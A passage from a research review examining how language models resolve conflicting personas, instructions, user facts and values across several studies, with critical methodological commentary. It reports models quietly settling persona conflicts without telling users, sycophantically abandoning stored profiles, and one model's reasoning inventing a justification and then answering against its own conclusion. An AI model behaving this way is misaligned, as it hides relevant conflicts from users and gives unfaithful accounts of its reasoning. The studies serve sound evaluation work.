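The models were Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Lee and colleagues ran each double prompt with the personas in both orders and sampled three replies each time. That makes 14,400 planned replies (8 pairs × 20 tasks × 5 models × 3 wordings × 2 orders × 3 samples). About 4% of requests in the whole study failed, and the researchers did not replace them.

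Each model could play each persona separately. On a stance scale that spans four points, the average replies under persona A alone and persona B alone differed by 2.92 to 3.89 points, depending on the pair. So if a model gives a muddled answer about the horse race when prompted with both personas, the cause is probably the combination rather than an inability to play one of them.

### Acknowledgement, form and stance

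A judge model, DeepSeek-v3.2, gave every reply three labels. The first records whether the reply acknowledges the conflict. It is "explicit" if the reply states that nobody could fully satisfy both personas, "implicit" if it only notes some tension, and "absent" otherwise.

The second label records the form of the answer. These invented replies to the horse-race question show the main forms:

- Dominance: the model bets the whole day's pay. This counts as dominance even if it spares a sentence for its cautious side.
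- Compromise: it bets a smaller sum and keeps the rest.
- Separation: it describes what its bold side would do, then what its cautious side would do, and leaves the matter there.
- Refusal: it declines to answer, or asks which persona the user wants.

The third label is a stance score from −2 (fully persona A, here the risk-taker) to +2 (fully persona B, here the risk-avoider). Responses of the same form can differ in stance. Betting half the money and betting the price of a coffee are both compromises, but a judge might score the first 0 and the second +1.

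### Which persona prevailed

Dominance was the most common form, at 45% of replies to the double prompts, followed by compromise at 30%, separation at 23% and refusal at 2%. Over half of the replies thus combined the two assigned personas or set them side by side, and the mixture formula cannot account for these with those two personas alone.

Among replies in which one persona dominated, persona A did so in 52% and persona B in 48%. This near-even split appears only when the pairs are pooled. In the market pair, 48% of all replies were buyer-dominant and 14% were seller-dominant. In the register pair (quantitative or plain language), 22% of all replies were plain-dominant and almost none were quantitative-dominant.

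The table shows which persona the compromises leaned towards, giving the average stance for each pair, split by which persona the prompt named first. Negative scores favour persona A and positive scores favour persona B.

| Persona A / persona B | Stance, A first | Stance, B first | Compromises leaning to A | Balanced | Leaning to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful / cautious | +0.38 | +0.13 | 15% | 66% | 19% |
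| Quantitative / plain | +0.62 | +0.56 | 2% | 53% | 45% |
| Buyer / seller | −0.99 | −0.17 | 62% | 30% | 7% |
| Affirming / challenging | +0.32 | +0.38 | 17% | 72% | 11% |
| Risk-seeking / risk-averse | −0.55 | +0.09 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Conservative / progressive | +0.34 | +0.02 | 3% | 76% | 21% |
| Deontologist / utilitarian | −0.25 | −0.55 | 22% | 46% | 32% |
| Introvert / extravert | −0.25 | −0.01 | 12% | 76% | 12% |

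Of the 4,348 compromises, 35% were off the midpoint. Lee and colleagues call this a hidden lean, because the reply looks even-handed but favours one persona. That description best fits the market, register, risk and political pairs, where the lean is plainly one-sided. In the moral, personality and assistance pairs, compromises leaned both ways at fairly similar rates, as one would expect from someone who weighs each case and sometimes comes down nearer one side. The most striking figure, 62% towards the buyer, comes from only 136 compromises, while the register pair supplied 954 compromises and nearly a third of all those that leaned.

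The order of the personas affected the replies, but it favored the first-named persona in four pairs and the second-named in the other four, so the effects largely cancelled in the overall average. Swapping the order moved that average by only 0.105, and the first-named persona came out ahead in 52.5% of replies with a nonzero stance. Ignoring direction, the average shift per pair was 0.34, and in the market pair it was 0.83.

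Lee and colleagues are right that a general preference for the first persona can't explain the uneven pairs, since the buyer has more influence on the replies in either order. But order still matters a good deal to which persona has more influence. The average reply in the risk pair favoured risk-taking when the prompt named the risk-taker first, and was close to neutral when it named the risk-avoider first. Any claim that these models prefer one of those two personas should therefore include how the experimenter introduced them.

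### How much the wording changes

To compare the three double prompts, Lee and colleagues used total variation distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of replies with form i under two prompts, then

TVD = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

The distance runs from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when the two prompts have no form in common. Suppose one prompt produces 50% dominance, 30% compromise and 20% separation, and another produces 40%, 20% and 40%. The differences are 10, 10 and 20 percentage points, and half their sum is 20 points, so the distance is 0.20. This means 20 of every 100 replies would need a different label to turn the first set of shares into the second. The sum is halved because it counts each relabeled reply twice, once in the form it leaves and once in the form it joins.

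The average distance between the three double prompts was 0.283. The noise floor, measured as the average distance between the conjunction and three paraphrases of it (such as "a bold risk-taker as well as a cautious risk-avoider"), was 0.032. The dual-persona prompt made separation more common, and the fused prompt made dominance more common. Wording mattered most in the personality pair (0.609) and the risk pair (0.518), and least in the moral pair (0.123). The risk pair's distance means that about half of the replies to questions like the horse-race bet would need a new label if the experimenter switched double prompts.

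The ratio of nearly nine to one is weaker evidence than it seems, because the paraphrases changed only a few connecting words. The main prompts also differed in whether they labelled the personas, how they laid out the descriptions and how they ended. A prompt that gives each persona its own labelled line practically shows the model how to lay out a separated answer. A fairer baseline would include edits of similar size that kept the assignment the same, such as putting the same labels on separate lines in the conjunction prompt.

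Lee and colleagues reported that wording changed the average stance of the replies much less than it changed their form. But an average can hide differences between individual replies, as Imel and Qi's work on probabilities showed. Here the average stance is 0 if every reply bets half the money, and also if half the replies bet everything and half bet nothing.

### Recognising a conflict and disclosing it

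When Lee and colleagues asked the models directly whether the two personas were compatible, 72% of replies said they were not. During the tasks, only 22% of replies said so, while 36% mentioned some tension and 42% gave no sign of the conflict. The gap appeared in all five models. It was largest in Llama 3.1 8B, which acknowledged the conflict in nearly every direct check but rarely while answering a task. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite raised the conflict unprompted more often than the others.

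Lee and colleagues infer that models can recognise the conflict but often settle it without telling the user, a behaviour they call silent arbitration. However, the direct question may itself have led the models to report a conflict, since asking whether two things are compatible hints that they might not be. A control that asked the same question about compatible personas, such as a plain-speaking introvert, would show how often the models report a conflict that isn't there, but the experiment has none. The 72% also comes from only eight direct questions, one for each pair.

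*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ran this control for conflicting task requirements. The researchers took 100 instructions for jobs such as writing an email and added demands that contradicted existing ones, such as asking for at least ten sentences when the instruction already required exactly five. GPT-4o mini, which is also in Lee and colleagues' study, answered 98% of the prompts with one conflict without mentioning the conflict. When told to look for conflicts and ask for clarification, it did so for 96% of those prompts, but also for 53% of the prompts with no conflict.

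So GPT-4o mini can tell the two kinds of prompt apart, but when it reports a conflict, that is weak evidence that there is one. If all of Lee and colleagues' models raised false alarms at that rate, only 19 of the 72 percentage points would reflect the particular personas. The real rate may well be lower, because the instruction from He and colleagues explicitly told the model to look for problems, and with the same instruction Claude 3.5 Haiku raised false alarms on only 22% of prompts without a conflict. The direct question could also have produced too few acknowledgements, because the prompt had just told the model that it was one person with both characters, which may have led it to defend the combination.

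*Solving versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) provides better evidence for the gap. It tested models on US tax cases with contradictory facts, such as a couple filing both jointly and separately in the same year. The researchers asked each model either to calculate the tax, with the option of returning no answer, or only to check whether the facts were sufficient and consistent. Four models were accurate on ordinary cases: GPT-5 mini, Qwen3.7-Plus, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5. On 108 contradictory cases, these models withheld an answer at most 15% of the time when calculating, but reported 75% to 83% of the contradictions when checking.

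False alarms can't account for much of that, because withholding an answer whenever the check flagged a contradiction lowered accuracy on clean cases by at most 5.1 percentage points. A general tendency to answer regardless doesn't explain it either. When a necessary figure such as the taxpayer's income was missing, the models almost never gave the answer to the original case. They missed contradictions in particular while calculating.

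Even so, a model that identifies a conflict when asked may not have detected it during the task, because the question requires a comparison that the task does not. "Silent arbitration" suggests that the model weighs one persona against the other without reporting it. The replies fit that account, but they fit equally well with a model that never compares the personas and continues in whichever voice the prompt and the task make more likely. Both models would write the same text, so telling them apart requires measuring activations.

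The model's silence about the conflict can also be defended. The prompt tells the model to answer as a single person, and a character who explains that its own description is impossible is no longer following that instruction. For the introvert and the extravert, silence is probably harmless, since a sociable person who needs evenings alone is easy to imagine. The market pair is different because, if an operator's prompt makes a model both buyer and seller, a customer who receives its advice has a strong interest in knowing that. A benchmark should therefore test whether the conflict changes the answer the user gets, rather than count every unmentioned conflict as the same failure.

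Larger models vary in how often they tell the user that instructions conflict. When an instruction contained one or two conflicts in He and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 alerted the user 45% of the time, mostly by asking for clarification, while GPT-4o answered without comment 97.5% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet alerted the user more often as conflicts accumulated, from 32% of the time with one or two to 64% with five or six.

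In *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, Kurfali and Östling hid three mutually exclusive statements in long documents and found that models almost always chose one confidently, favoring repeated and recent information. A study by He and colleagues also found that models followed a demand more often when it came later in the prompt. Models given conflicting personas don't show the same general preference for the latest instruction, so a remedy for conflicting requirements may not work for conflicting personas.

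### How far to trust the judge

DeepSeek-v3.2 assigned every label in the main results of *Silent Arbitration*. Lee and colleagues chose it after five judge models labelled the same 120 replies, because it matched the majority of the other judges on the form of the answer 84% of the time. That figure measures agreement among language models, which may share the same mistakes. By contrast, GPT-4o, the judge used by He and colleagues, agreed with 98% of the labels they assigned to 400 replies by hand.

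The five judges agreed closely on stance, with an average kappa of 0.84 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect), but less on form, with an average of 0.62. On form, they disagreed most about the label "separation", which Mistral Large gave to 47% of the replies and the other judges gave to between 18% and 24%. A reply that presents two sides and then leans slightly towards one could reasonably count as separation, compromise or dominance.

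Lee and colleagues then had a second judge, GLM-5.2, score the full set of replies. The proportions of each form barely changed, at 47% dominance, 29% compromise, 22% separation and 2% refusal. But GLM placed 54% of compromises off the midpoint, while DeepSeek placed 35% there. Both judges' scores therefore support the finding that many compromises lean toward one persona, but the proportion depends heavily on the judge. The researchers also report that the acknowledgement labels are more sensitive to the choice of judge, and they use GLM only to check the other results. The 22% disclosure rate is therefore less reliable than the 45% dominance rate.

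For two pairs, Lee and colleagues used counts that need no judge. The models wrote 12 to 19 digits per 100 words with the quantitative persona alone, and 0.6 to 2.5 with the plain persona alone. Under the double prompts, they wrote far fewer digits than with the quantitative persona alone, which Lee and colleagues take as support for a lean towards plain language. But a reply halfway between the two personas would also contain far fewer digits, so the counts should be compared with the midpoint of the two baselines.

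### When opposed identities return a model to its default

Few experiments put true opposites in one prompt. *Modeling Complex Behaviors* (2026), which combines personality traits in models that process images and text, avoids asking for high and low levels of the same trait so that the instructions will not conflict. Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024) did combine opposites, in a robustness check for *Persona Setting Pitfall*. They told GPT-4o that it was both a Democrat who wanted more government services and a Republican who wanted fewer, and tried both orders. The model then rated six statements of Democratic values and six of Republican values from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree).

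| Identity in the prompt | Democratic statements | Republican statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2.43 | −1.53 | 3.96 |
| Democrat | +2.84 | −2.54 | 5.38 |
| Republican | −0.54 | +0.90 | −1.44 |
| Both | +2.03 | −1.56 | 3.59 |

If the model had answered half the time as the Democrat and half as the Republican, the gap would have been (5.38 − 1.44) / 2 = 1.97. The actual gap was 3.59, close to the result with no identity. GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern, with a gap of 3.52 under both identities and 3.98 under none. One explanation is that the two instructions roughly cancelled out and the models answered as their default assistant persona.

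Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o answered as the Democrat about 74% of the time and as the Republican otherwise. Its averages would then be +1.96 and −1.65, also close to what Dong and colleagues observed. The spread of the ratings could distinguish between these explanations. On the Democratic statements, the standard deviation was 0.57 when the prompt assigned no identity, and a 74–26 mixture would raise it to about 1.8 because roughly a quarter of the ratings would come from the Republican persona.

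Lee and colleagues' political pair leans the same way, but much less. Its average stance was +0.34 towards the progressive when the conservative came first, and +0.02 in the other order. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the gap. Dong and colleagues allowed only a rating with no explanation, so GPT-4o could neither separate the two views nor mention the conflict. Their identity descriptions also covered only the size of government, while many of the statements were about matters such as abortion and marijuana, where the model had only the party labels to go on. Lee and colleagues' personas described a broader outlook, so the model had less to fill in from its default persona.

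## Personas against user facts, rival instructions and examples

Lee and colleagues put both personas in the same system prompt, so neither had priority. In ordinary use, conflicting cues often come from different sources. For example, a company's stored notes about a customer may be out of date, a user may assign a character that the operator didn't choose, or a model's earlier replies may depart from what the user asked for. The source and timing of each cue then give the model some reason to prefer one. In this section, coherence means how well a reply fits the cue that should take priority. The experimenters decided in advance which cue that was, and their choice is sometimes debatable.

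### A stored profile and a user who contradicts it

In *I Know, but I Don’t Know!*, Koo, Kim and Lim (2026) gave models a short profile of the user and then had the user contradict it. They call this profile a persona, although it isn't a character for the model to play. In one case, the profile includes "I like to play with my dolls", and the user says, "I don't like playing with dolls at all." Koo and colleagues took conversations from an existing collection, in which people had been assigned profiles, and used GPT-4o to reverse statements that had originally matched the profile.

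A judge model labelled each reply. A reply is adhering if it sides with the profile and questions the user's statement, sycophantic if it simply agrees with the user, and wavering if it is evasive or muddles the two. If a and s are the shares of adhering and sycophantic replies, the score is

APC = (1 + a − s) / 2.

APC stands for "adherence in persona conflict", and a score of 0.5 means replies that kept to the persona were as common as replies that agreed with the user. In single exchanges, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.18, Mistral 7B 0.34, Llama 3.1 8B 0.49 and Claude 3.5 Haiku 0.52. Less than 1.5% of each model's replies wavered, so GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed with the user about 82% of the time and Claude about 48%.

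All four models adhered more when the researchers turned the user's statement into a question such as "You know I don't like the band Up at all, right?", perhaps because the question is about what the model knows, which makes the profile directly relevant. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave way most often on habits and routines, and Claude on past experiences. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help. It raised the scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral in longer conversations but lowered Claude's from 0.56 to 0.47.

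Koo and colleagues also varied where the contradiction appeared in a longer conversation. Claude scored 0.56 when only the user's latest remark contradicted the profile and 0.80 when only the earlier conversation did. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.22 and 0.59. The researchers conclude that a conflicting latest remark undermines adherence more. But when only the earlier conversation conflicts, the latest remark agrees with the profile, as when a user who had denied being a Taylor Swift fan ends by praising her new album. A model that simply agrees with the latest remark would count as adhering in that case.

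A fairer comparison keeps the latest remark contradictory and changes only the history. Adding a contradictory history lowered all four models' scores, with Claude's falling from 0.56 to 0.40. Models therefore seem more likely to follow the user over the profile when the user repeats the contradiction. Wavering was most common, at 3% to 7%, when the user had contradicted the profile earlier but now agreed with it.

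The main weakness is that the prompt gave the models little reason to defend the profile, telling them only that they "can refer to" it. It also told them to avoid questions, which ruled out asking whether the user used to like dolls, the most natural response to the doll case. The judge's instructions also discouraged the wavering label, so the true rate of wavering may be higher.

"Sycophantic" is also a harsh word for believing what people say about their own lives. When the profile listed two cats for a user who then denied owning any, Llama replied, "I highly doubt that", while Claude pointed out the change and asked about it. Under the judge's instructions, both replies would count as adhering, but only Claude's would be welcome from a real assistant. A better test would distinguish noticing a discrepancy from refusing a correction.

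### Two personas at different levels of priority

Users know their own tastes best, but they may not have the authority to replace a character that an operator has assigned. Some developers train models to prioritize the system prompt over the user's message, and the user's message over text returned by tools such as a web search. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (Moon, Hwang and Jung, 2026) tested whether models follow this ranking when the messages are in different languages.

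For the persona part of the study, the researchers made 100 pairs of expert personas from different fields, such as a hydrologist and a fashion designer. They put one persona in a higher-priority message and the other in a lower-priority one, and asked the model to introduce itself. They tested all 36 combinations of English, German, French, Spanish, Hindi and Chinese. GPT-5-mini judged which persona, if either, the introduction matched.

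The table shows each model's score under conflict divided by its score when only the higher-priority persona was present, averaged across GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3-30B and Mistral Small 3.2. A model that kept the higher-priority persona 98% of the time without a rival and 70% with one would get 71%.

| Language | Higher-priority persona in this language | Lower-priority persona in this language |
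|---|---|---|
| English | 74.2% | 69.7% |
| German | 73.3% | 66.9% |
| French | 70.4% | 68.1% |
| Spanish | 68.1% | 67.7% |
| Hindi | 65.5% | 71.8% |
| Chinese | 64.7% | 72.0% |

An operator's persona held up best in English and worst in Chinese, with a gap of 9.6 percentage points. In the lower position, a German persona was hardest to override and a Chinese one easiest. The ranking of sources stayed the same throughout, so a model that applied it consistently would show none of these differences.

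The models behind these averages differed widely. Across all the study's conflicts, which also covered formatting rules, tasks and access control, GPT-5 retained 96% to 98% of its performance whatever the language of the higher-priority message. Qwen3-30B retained only 20% to 25%, and did best when that message was in Chinese. Mistral Small favoured European languages. Moon and colleagues suggest that a model gives extra weight to the languages it specialises in, whichever source uses them.

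For most kinds of conflict, models also followed the ranking better when the two messages were in different languages. The researchers think the change of language may help a model keep the instructions apart. For personas, this advantage was close to zero after statistical adjustment, perhaps because personas such as a hydrologist and a fashion designer are already easy to tell apart.

The main limitation for persona research is that a self-introduction shows which character the model names, but not whether it would then reason or make choices as that character. Two professions are also less opposed than a buyer and a seller, since one person could have both professions. The judge had no label for an introduction that claimed both, so these results can't show how often the models blended the personas.

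### An instruction against the model's own record

A conversation history may also make a model seem to have disobeyed an instruction many times. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, created such histories by writing the assistant's earlier replies. In one version, the user asks for the answer "USA" to every question, but the inserted replies all say "EU". They then ask the model a new question, such as the atomic number of carbon. Answering "USA" follows the instruction, while answering "EU" follows the pattern of earlier replies.

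Five of the instructions called for a fixed phrase like this. Another eight called for a full reply, such as a translation into Russian after a series of French ones, or an answer from a casual, emoji-using persona after formal academic ones. Each conversation contained 1 to 50 contrary replies. In the table, the takeover point is the smallest number of contrary replies at which a model followed the instruction half the time or less. The percentages are averages over all conversation lengths.

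| Model | Fixed phrase: followed instruction | Takeover point | Full reply: followed instruction | Takeover point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | None by 50 | 70% | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 50 | 57% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26% | 3 | 32% | 4 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11% | 2 | 22% | 3 |
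| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 8% | 2 | 38% | 6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4% | 2 | 42% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

With fixed phrases, nine of the 13 models had reached the takeover point by the third contrary reply. General ability doesn't explain the differences between models, because scores on fixed phrases had no significant correlation with scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Training may explain some of them. After developers trained OLMo on preferences between replies, its average rose from 4% to 11% on fixed phrases and from 4% to 22% on full replies. A further stage of reinforcement learning added nothing. Camassa and Shiller could not explain why the two Llama models did so well.

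The content of the instruction also mattered, especially for Claude Opus 4.6. It followed 87% of instructions to state something true or friendly, such as "I love being helpful", but only 6% of instructions to state the opposite. A model's default assistant persona would make the friendly phrase more likely, whether the phrase appeared in the instruction or in the earlier replies. When the instruction was to say "I hate being helpful", the earlier replies always said "I love being helpful", so the experiment can't separate a weaker tendency to follow the instruction from a stronger tendency to continue the pattern.

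### Why varied replies resist the pattern

Most models followed the instruction more often when they had to write a full reply. This could be because they had to process the question, or because the earlier replies were not all identical. Camassa and Shiller separated these explanations with two further tasks. In one, the model had to classify each question as "science" or "humanities" after replies that all said "economics". The model had to process the question but give only a one-word answer. In the other, the model had to ignore the question and write a few sentences about a random topic from one category, such as animals, after replies about another, such as geography.

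Gemma 3 27B followed the instruction 8% of the time with "USA", 20% with the classification and 40% to 42% with the random facts. GPT-5.2 followed it 10%, 17% and 79% to 94% of the time, respectively. For these two models, varied replies increased compliance far more than engagement with the question did.

The suggested mechanism is copying. Language models contain components called induction heads, which find an earlier passage resembling the current one and make whatever followed it more likely to be repeated. Copying supplies the complete answer if every earlier reply is "EU", but copying word for word is less useful if the replies are different sentences about geography. The model then has to recognise what the replies have in common, and the written instruction may have more influence at that more abstract level. This explanation remains a hypothesis because Camassa and Shiller did not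 measure activations in this experiment.

Llama 3.3 70B did the reverse, following the instruction 99% of the time with "USA" and 93% with the classification, but only 51% to 73% with the random facts. The researchers attribute its lack of improvement to scores already near the maximum, but that can't explain a fall of at least 26 percentage points from the "USA" score. The varied replies were also longer, and the study did not test variety and length separately. Its conclusion that variety is the main source of resistance therefore fits only two of the three models, and length may explain part of the effect.

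### What reasoning, warnings and predictions change

Reasoning before answering helped both models that Camassa and Shiller tested. With fixed phrases, GPT-5.2 rose from 17% to 64% in this comparison, and Hermes-4 70B rose from 2% to 68%. With full replies, GPT-5.2 rose from 57% to 92%, and Hermes-4 70B rose from 4% to 60%.

Hermes's reasoning did not always determine its answer. In one case, the reasoning described the earlier "EU" replies as mistakes and settled on "USA", but the final answer was "EU". In another, the user had asked for "I hate being helpful", but the inserted replies said "I love being helpful". The reasoning explained this with an invented claim that the assistant's programming probably prevented negative statements, and Hermes continued the pattern.

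An explicit warning had mixed effects. Six models were told that the researchers had written the earlier answers in advance and would stop at some point, and that the model should then take care to follow the instruction. On the "USA" task, Gemma 3 12B improved from 14% to 54%, Gemma 3 27B from 8% to 35%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 37% to 46%. GPT-5.2 went from 73% to 90%, though it started much higher than in the main experiment. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed, from 7% to 11%.

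Llama 3.3 70B fell from 100% to 52%. Camassa and Shiller call this probable noise, because they ran only 15 trials at each conversation length. But a fall from 15 successes to about eight would be unlikely by chance even in one set of trials, and the averages cover many sets. The warning may have confused the model, because it mentioned the rival answer and did not say when the prepared replies would end. Llama may have continued them as if that were its task.

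The models also predicted their own resistance poorly. Although 83.5% of their predictions about what they would do with the fixed phrases were right, this was mainly because most models predicted that they would follow the pattern and then did. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would follow the instruction in 14% of trials but did so in 93%. Making the prediction also changed behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 41% to 14%, while GPT-5.2 rose from 10% to 33%. A model's prediction may also be based on the same misleading record as its answer.

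All these conversations were artificial, since few users would keep asking about chemistry after an assistant had ignored them 50 times. The study shows how strongly a model's apparent history can influence it, but the takeover points probably don't apply to ordinary use.

### Conflicting requirements and values

In the writing tasks that He and colleagues tested, models were more likely to satisfy a demand when it came last, but they did not reliably follow the last demand over the one it contradicted. When a new demand came before the original, GPT-4o satisfied the new one 24% of the time and the original 65%. When the new demand came after, the rates were 43% and 44%. Coming last thus raised the rate for either demand by about 20 percentage points, but four of the seven models still satisfied the original more often when the new demand followed it.

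The same study measured how well models detected a conflict when asked, using the F1 score, which penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest at 91.5%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 87.3%, while most models with fewer than 7 billion parameters scored around or below the 49.4% expected from guessing. Yet DeepSeek-R1 did not mention the conflict in at least 96% of its ordinary replies.

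Conflicts between values are harder to score because there may be no correct answer. Liu, Ghate and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, built a system called ConflictScope that writes scenarios in which two chosen values conflict. A second model plays the user, and the researchers infer a ranking of values from the tested model's free-text replies. In one scenario, a 74-year-old nursing home resident has advanced pancreatic cancer but believes that her condition is treatable. A model advising someone involved in her care might have to weigh honesty against sparing her distress.

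Free-text replies are useful here because stated values can be a poor guide to choices. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compared ten models' answers to a values questionnaire with their responses to concrete conflicts. In the conflicts, the models generally gave less priority to abstract values concerned with society as a whole and more to established practices, personal agency and the welfare of people close at hand. The rankings are relative, so a value can fall because others rose. The shift could be a form of incoherence, but people also rank values differently once they know what is at stake, which a questionnaire mostly leaves out.

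### Incoherence or a sensible reading

Models are often right to follow a later cue over an earlier one. A user who says they have no cats has given better evidence than an old profile. Later text can also clarify what an earlier instruction meant. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) studies this with a rule that redefines a word, followed by a sentence that uses the word. Models' behaviour depended on how the sentence related to the rule, so the later text could change how they interpreted the rule as well as whether they obeyed it.

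Hermes offered a similar defence in one of Camassa and Shiller's conversations. The user had asked for Russian translations but had received French ones for 43 turns, and Hermes reasoned that the user had probably meant French all along. Suppose a user who wants Russian objects to each French reply with probability 0.1, and a user who wants French never objects. Each turn without an objection then multiplies the odds that the user wants Russian by 0.9. If the odds start at 99 to 1, they fall to 89 to 1 after one French reply and to about even after 43. On these assumptions, Hermes's conclusion was reasonable, but giving way after a single French reply would not be.

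This defence explains only some of the results, because a model inferring the user's wishes should respond similarly to similar evidence. A user's silence is about as informative after a run of irrelevant facts as after a run of "EU" replies, yet GPT-5.2 resisted the facts far better. Translating a persona into Chinese doesn't change the authority of the person who assigned it. But a warning that someone else wrote the earlier replies removes most of their value as evidence, so it should have changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers much more than it did.

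A reply that follows one cue is weak evidence that the model has discarded the other or settled on a single interpretation of the conversation. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) gave models of three sizes four worked examples, three following one arithmetic rule and one following another. Linear probes detected both rules at above-baseline levels, though they may have detected only that the prompt contained an example of each rule, not that the model was considering both as answers.

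## Personas whose own descriptions contradict themselves

The traits in a single persona's description can also conflict. Some combinations are rare but possible, such as a liberal who wants higher military spending. Others are logically impossible, such as an only child with two sisters.

The difference affects how a researcher can score a reply. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) grades replies on faithfulness to a character's profile and on logical consistency. A model playing the liberal can do well on both, but a model playing the only child has to contradict itself or drop part of the profile. In this section, coherence therefore means both whether a description could be true of someone and how well the model's answers fit it.

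### Unusual people and typical answers

Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, called a persona incongruous if one of its traits makes another less likely in survey data. They paired a demographic label, such as "liberal" or "female", with a stance on an issue, and asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, two Llama 2 chat models and four Tulu 2 models to write statements that this person would agree with. GPT-4 then judged whether each statement supported the assigned stance or the opposite one.

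On political issues, 92.5% of statements supported the assigned stance when the label matched it, compared with 75.9% when the label clashed. The gap was smaller for race (89.1% and 81.2%) and gender (82.8% and 78.1%), and averaged 9.7 percentage points across the three categories. With no label, 91.6% of the political statements supported the assigned stance, so the stances themselves weren't too hard for the models. Adding a matching label barely changed that share, but a clashing label lowered it by about 16 points. Some statements took the stereotypical view for the label even though the prompt asked for the opposite.

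Many people hold political beliefs that don't match their stated ideology. In the survey data that Liu and colleagues used, 44.5% of Americans who called themselves liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, define the idea through probabilities. They give a model a backstory B and ask it questions from the American Trends Panel, a survey by the Pew Research Center. For each question q, C_q is the set of answers that people with that backstory commonly give. If ŷ_q is the model's answer and n is the number of questions, then

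Congruity(B) = (1/n) Σ_q 1(ŷ_q ∈ C_q),

where 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A model that gives common answers to nine of 12 questions scores 0.75. An incongruous answer, by contrast, is one that is improbable for the group but true of the particular person. Their example is a climate activist who opposes phasing out coal because a stable power grid matters more.

The first definition describes the model's answers and the second describes the person's, so they aren't opposites. The threshold for "incongruous" is also low. Chu and colleagues apply the label when a person's stance differs from the group's most common one, which happened in 60.72% of cases. If 40% of a group give one answer and 35% give another, the second answer counts as incongruous, although few people would call it strange.

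### Do models drift towards the typical answer?

Chu and colleagues argue that ordinary prompting makes a model fall back on the typical answer, and they built a method called QuirkyMind to correct this. The table shows the percentage of times each model chose the respondent's real answer, with a plain prompt and with QuirkyMind.

| Model | Congruous, plain prompt | Congruous, QuirkyMind | Incongruous, plain prompt | Incongruous, QuirkyMind |
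|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6 | 35.4 | 28.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.3 | 39.8 | 27.8 | 36.5 |
| Mistral 3 8B | 28.5 | 40.6 | 26.8 | 38.2 |

The plain-prompt results don't show the drift. A model that always gave its persona's most typical answer would do very well on the congruous cases and very badly on the incongruous ones, but all three models did about equally badly on both. The sample questions offer four options, so random guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

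The backstories may explain the low scores. One describes the respondent only as a conservative who earns between $50,000 and $60,000, and the model must then answer whether too few women hold top executive jobs. The prompt doesn't include this respondent's opinion on the question. Liu and colleagues stated the unusual stance in their prompts, so a wrong answer meant the model had failed to follow the description. Their results are much better evidence that models tend towards stereotypes, although they come from older models.

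### How the correction works

QuirkyMind first represents the persona in two ways. It keeps the exact words of the backstory and question, and a separate encoder compresses them into one vector, which a small network turns into 32 extra input vectors for the language model. This is meant to keep the persona's overall meaning available even if later text draws attention away from the wording.

Training then goes through a simulated dialogue of survey questions and the respondent's real answers. It alternates between two goals, and the first is to move the model's internal state closer to the correct answer r than to the other options. The quantity to minimise is

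L = −ln [exp(s(r)) / Σ exp(s(r′))],

where s measures the similarity between the state and an answer, and the sum runs over all the options r′. Suppose the scores are 2 for the correct answer and 1 and 0 for two others. The fraction is then 0.67 and L is 0.41. If training raises the correct answer's score to 3, the fraction rises to 0.84 and L falls to 0.17. The second goal is to make the model produce the correct answer in words. A last stage trains small add-on weights for the task and leaves the original model unchanged.

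The method raised accuracy by 5.5 to 11.4 percentage points on incongruous cases and by slightly more, 6.8 to 12.1 points, on congruous ones, so it seems to improve predictions in general, not specifically for unusual people. The corrected model also receives the respondent's earlier answers, which the plain prompt leaves out, and part of the gain may come from this extra information.

The politics results need particular caution. All three models scored exactly 13.8% on politics with the plain prompt. With QuirkyMind, Mistral scored 47.2% and Llama 48.4%, while Qwen averaged 30.8% with a spread consistent with one run near 14% and another near 47%. This suggests the models gave nearly everyone the same answer, and that training sometimes switched them to a more popular one. If so, the higher scores are weak evidence of how well the models follow individual personas. Llama's 48.4% also conflicts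 with its politics scores of 17.9% on congruous cases and 12.3% on incongruous ones, because an overall score can't be higher than both of its parts.

Politics doesn't account for the whole difference, though. Excluding that topic, Llama averaged 39.5% with the full method and 29.4% without the step that moves the internal state towards the correct answer.

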